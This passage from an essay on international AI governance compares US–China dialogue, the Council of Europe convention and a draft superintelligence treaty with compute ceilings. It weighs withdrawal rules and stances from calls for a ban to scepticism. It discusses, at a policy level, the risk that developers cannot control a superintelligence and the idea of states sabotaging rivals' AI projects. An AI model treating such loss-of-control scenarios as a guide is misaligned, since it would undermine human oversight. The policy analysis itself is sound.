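In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's membership by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. After the Washington summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports. This objection is about who would hold the power, so someone who believes the danger is real could still make it. It also rules out most forms of the global enforcement that would be needed under Bostrom's vulnerable world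 hypothesis.

The first binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The United States, Britain and the EU signed the treaty at once, but China has not signed. It takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, which had not happened by the end of 2025.

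The convention would do little to prevent either failure with the most advanced AI. It requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities, or companies acting for them, use AI. For other companies, each party may apply the convention's duties or choose different measures. National defence is outside its scope, parties need not apply it to national security, and it mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet in use. A secret race between two armies or a reckless training run in a private laboratory could therefore go ahead without breaching it. Each party must consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban, but may decide for itself.

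### What a real limit would contain

More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with strong enforcement. That deadline is weeks away, and the closest the two leading powers have come to an agreement is "minimum guardrails", which they have not defined.

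The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much more specific. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20 times the proposed limit, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe. The limits would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk.

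The bargain that Stafford and Trager modelled requires much less. Only the laggard stops its research, and in return the leader shares its older discoveries.

| | US–China channel | Council of Europe convention | Leader–laggard bargain | Draft superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Incidents and views on risk | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | The laggard's research | Large training runs, chips and some research |
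| Members | Two | Council members and others that join | Two | The United States and China first, then others |
| Trigger | An incident, undefined | Use of AI that affects rights | A suitable gap between the two | A training run or chip cluster above the limit |
| Verification | None announced | Reports by the parties | Some, but it need not be perfect | Chip tracking and inspections |
| Enforcement | None | Review by the other parties | The race resumes | Sanctions, with disruption as a last resort |
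| End | None set | A party may leave after about three months | The leader reaches transformative AI | When development is safe |
| Failure addressed | Curse, slightly | Neither at the frontier | Tragedy | Both |

The draft's inspections and sanctions counter the tragedy of the commons, because they assure each side that the other is holding back and penalize cheating. Denying chips to outsiders mainly counters the unilateralist's curse, since it leaves fewer actors able to make a catastrophic mistake. The ceiling on training counters both, because it removes the incentive to cut corners and takes the decision to proceed away from the most optimistic laboratory.

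The members could still all be wrong about where to set the ceiling. Everyone could lawfully approach the danger if it is too high, and the world would lose benefits such as better medicines if it is too low. Somebody therefore has to decide when to move it, but the draft's condition that development be safe is hard to apply while experts disagree about what is safe.

Others want to control the speed of development instead of stopping it, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). One way would be to set a ceiling on training computation and raise it in steps. Doubling the ceiling every three months would raise it from 10^24 to 10^27 operations in about two and a half years, with time to test systems at each level. Governments might accept this more readily than a ban because their companies could keep improving their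 systems. But inspectors would have to measure training runs just as carefully, and the steps would protect against the unilateralist's curse only if someone other than the developer could block the next increase.

### Revising, leaving and ending an agreement

Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment normally binds only the parties that accept it. This would seriously weaken a treaty that sets a numerical limit on computing power, because members that rejected a new limit could keep the old one. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a ceiling of 10^24 has to fall to about 1.3 × 10^23 within three years to stay as strict. The Montreal Protocol avoids this problem. Its parties try to adjust the limits on listed chemicals by consensus but can do so by a two-thirds vote if that fails, and the result binds all of them.

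A state may also want to leave an agreement. Finke proposes four months' notice, based on how quickly a state could build a frontier data centre. But a state that already uses such data centres for permitted work could switch them to a forbidden training run on the day it left. Even if inspectors stayed until the last day, the notice period would protect the other members only if they used it to prepare or negotiate.

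Finke found no conditions for ending the whole agreement in any of the treaties he examined. An older arms treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, limited battleships and allowed any party to end it for everyone by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of nearly twice the permitted size, which it had started designing while the treaty was still in force. In 1938 the US Congress voted to enlarge the American navy by a fifth. The long notice period did not prevent an arms race, though it gave all the parties time to prepare for one.

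A race after an AI pause could be far more sudden. At the growth rates in Gan's model, developers would have 64 times as much computing power after a 36-month pause and could do research eight times as fast, so work that took two years before the pause would take three months. Even if governments used the pause to make AI safer, they would have very little time to notice a mistake once the pause ended.

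An agreement can reduce this danger by limiting the number of chips as well as their use, or by lifting the ceiling gradually. It can also make its end depend on evidence instead of a fixed date. A fixed date gives both sides a reason to stockpile chips and prepare for the restart, and the threat of ending cooperation becomes a weaker deterrent as the date approaches.

Someone must then judge whether the evidence justifies lifting the limits. Assuming the usual errors in judgment, if either the United States or China can lift the limits alone, the chance that they are lifted when this is harmful (V* = −1) is again 29.2 percent. Requiring both to agree reduces that chance to 2.5 percent, but there is then a 29.2 percent chance that the limits stay in place when lifting them would be beneficial (V* = +1).

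A right to withdraw undermines this protection, because a state that cannot persuade the other to lift the limits can give notice, wait four months and go ahead alone. A state that withdraws must therefore lose something, such as access to shared technology or imported chips. Forbidding withdrawal altogether would probably fail, since states would be less willing to join and a determined one would leave anyway, as North Korea showed.

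### Those who want a ban

Much of the disagreement about these proposals depends on how likely people think a catastrophe is and what they would give up to avoid it. In the earlier example, a government valued mutual restraint at 0.6 and sole possession of a safe superintelligence at 1. If its rival held back, that government would do better to race unless it thought the chance of catastrophe was above 40 percent. If the agreement preserved more of AI's ordinary benefits, so that restraint was worth 0.9, the government would do better to hold back at any risk above 10 percent. Supporters of an agreement can therefore try to persuade governments that the danger is greater, or offer them a better deal.

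The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that with present methods no developer could control a superintelligence, whatever the developer's intentions. If they are right, no country would gain by building one first, and governments that understood this would need little more than assurance that the others would also refrain.

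The strongest argument for the ban is that nobody could correct a fatal mistake afterwards. The condition for lifting it, "broad scientific consensus", is harder to defend. It could give a cautious minority something close to a veto, and scientists may struggle to agree that a system is safe when nobody is allowed to build it. A ban also has to define what it forbids, and Trump and Xi did not even define "minimum".

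### Those who prefer modest steps

For now, the US and Chinese governments both favour modest steps. China's government described the dialogue as an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). An article from China's Fudan University (2026) on the Beijing summit calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would deliver.

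The usual argument for small agreements is that they lead to larger ones. In June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. Less than two months later, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. This sequence is encouraging, but it does not show that the hotline helped bring about the treaty, since the crisis had frightened both governments into wanting the two agreements. Politicians could also announce small agreements instead of agreeing to limits. The incident channel will be easier to judge once a government has used it to report an embarrassing incident of its own.

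### Those who trust a lead

Many American officials think staying ahead is safer than any pact. Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). Banks and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also worry that the American lead is shrinking. In May Bessent argued that Beijing was willing to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. After Shenzhen he called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

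Chinese commentators, by contrast, believed that Washington had asked for a dialogue because it feared losing the race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, in July, Asia Times (2026) reported. They also expected American restrictions to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If each side thinks the other is negotiating out of weakness, each has a reason to press its advantage before conceding anything.

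Unlike a promise alone, a lead protects a government against a partner that cheats. It can also give the government time for safety work. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model supports this up to a point, because a leader with a larger margin can be more cautious. But the leader has to use that margin for safety, and a government anxious to keep every month of its lead may not. A lead also doesn't protect against the leader's own mistakes.

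In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to dominating the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with physical ones. They think the threat of sabotage could deter a reckless bid for superintelligence. It could also start a war if one side misread the other's progress, so even deterrence would work better with a reliable way to exchange information.

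### Those who doubt the danger

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise that superintelligence calls for emergency measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because people and institutions adapt slowly. They expect humans to keep control through ordinary means such as audits, access limits and fail-safes. They argue that trying to stop the technology from spreading would concentrate it in a few hands and make society more fragile.

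The warning about concentrated power is sound, and it applies to the draft treaty, which would place the most important decisions about AI in very few hands. The argument from slow adoption is less reassuring. It applies to how quickly AI transforms hospitals or factories, but a laboratory accident or the release of one dangerous model could happen before those changes do. Capabilities have also grown very fast since that argument was made, which leaves less time for ordinary safeguards to develop.

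Narayanan and Kapoor favour some of the measures discussed here, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, because both would show whether the sceptics or the alarmed are closer to the truth. A government that shares their doubts would have little reason to agree to a ceiling on training, but it could support a working system for reporting incidents.
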